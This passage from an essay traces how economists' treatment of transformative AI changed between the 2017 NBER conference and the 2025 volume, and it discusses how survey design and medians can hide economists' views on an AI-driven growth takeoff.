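At the 2017 conference, two papers each had one part on the singularity. The publisher of the 2019 conference volume called artificial general intelligence "still-hypothetical". Eight years after the conference, NBER devoted a whole volume to *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who had all presented papers in Toronto in 2017, wrote its introduction.

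The change is clearest in the work of the original organisers. In 2017, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb analysed AI as a tool that makes better predictions and leaves people to judge what the outcomes are worth. Their paper in the new volume is "Genius on Demand: The Value of Transformative Artificial Intelligence". Luis Garicano was its discussant (Garicano 2025, *Comment on "Genius on Demand"*). Aghion and colleagues had used his theory of the firm in the part of their 2017 paper on how companies organise their staff. In that theory, employees solve the easy problems themselves and pass the hard ones up to more skilled colleagues. An AI that could solve the hardest problems would change the role of the people at the top of such a firm.

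The new volume is good evidence that these economists had changed what they considered worth studying. It is weaker evidence about economists in general, because so many of its contributors had also contributed in 2017. Those contributors had watched AI improve for eight years in between, so their interest in transformative AI in 2025 doesn't show that they already expected it in 2017.

### From invited papers to a profession

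Six of the 2019 volume's 44 contributors wrote about a singularity or about machines that surpass people at everything: Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones, Charles Jones, Francois, Korinek and Stiglitz. This share, about one in seven, doesn't measure how many economists took the idea seriously. Contributors wrote on their own specialities, so an expert on privacy who didn't mention superintelligence was not rejecting it, and those who did write about it may have considered it unlikely.

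A paper with several authors also hides their differences. Since 2017, Aghion has put AI's contribution to productivity growth at 0.7 percentage points a year over ten years, and Charles Jones has argued that growth could explode slowly. These views are compatible, but a reader could not have predicted either from their joint chapter.

Surveys can correct for some of this, because researchers can ask the same question of many economists, including those who would never write a paper on AI. But the wording matters a great deal. Suppose one economist sees an 80 percent chance of highly capable AI and thinks it would raise growth from 2 to 3 percent. Another sees only a 10 percent chance but thinks it would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent. Both expect growth of 2.8 percent on average, so a survey that asked only for expected growth would show them in complete agreement, even though only the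 second thinks such AI would cause something close to a takeoff.

Bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI becomes very capable, so an economist's low growth forecast does not prove that they doubt the technology. Researchers have to ask separately how capable AI will become and what capable AI would do to the economy, as Karger and colleagues did. Their experts disagreed more about the economic effects than about AI's capabilities. The 2017 chapter deals with the economic effects.

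A median can also hide a minority view. If 80 of 100 economists expect growth of 2.5 percent and 20 expect 30 percent, the median is 2.5 percent, just as it would be if all 100 expected 2.5 percent. To measure openness to a takeoff, a survey has to report the full distribution of answers or ask each economist for the probability that growth will exceed a threshold such as 30 percent a year. It would also need a separate question about extinction or loss of control, since an economist can expect slow growth and still fear either outcome.
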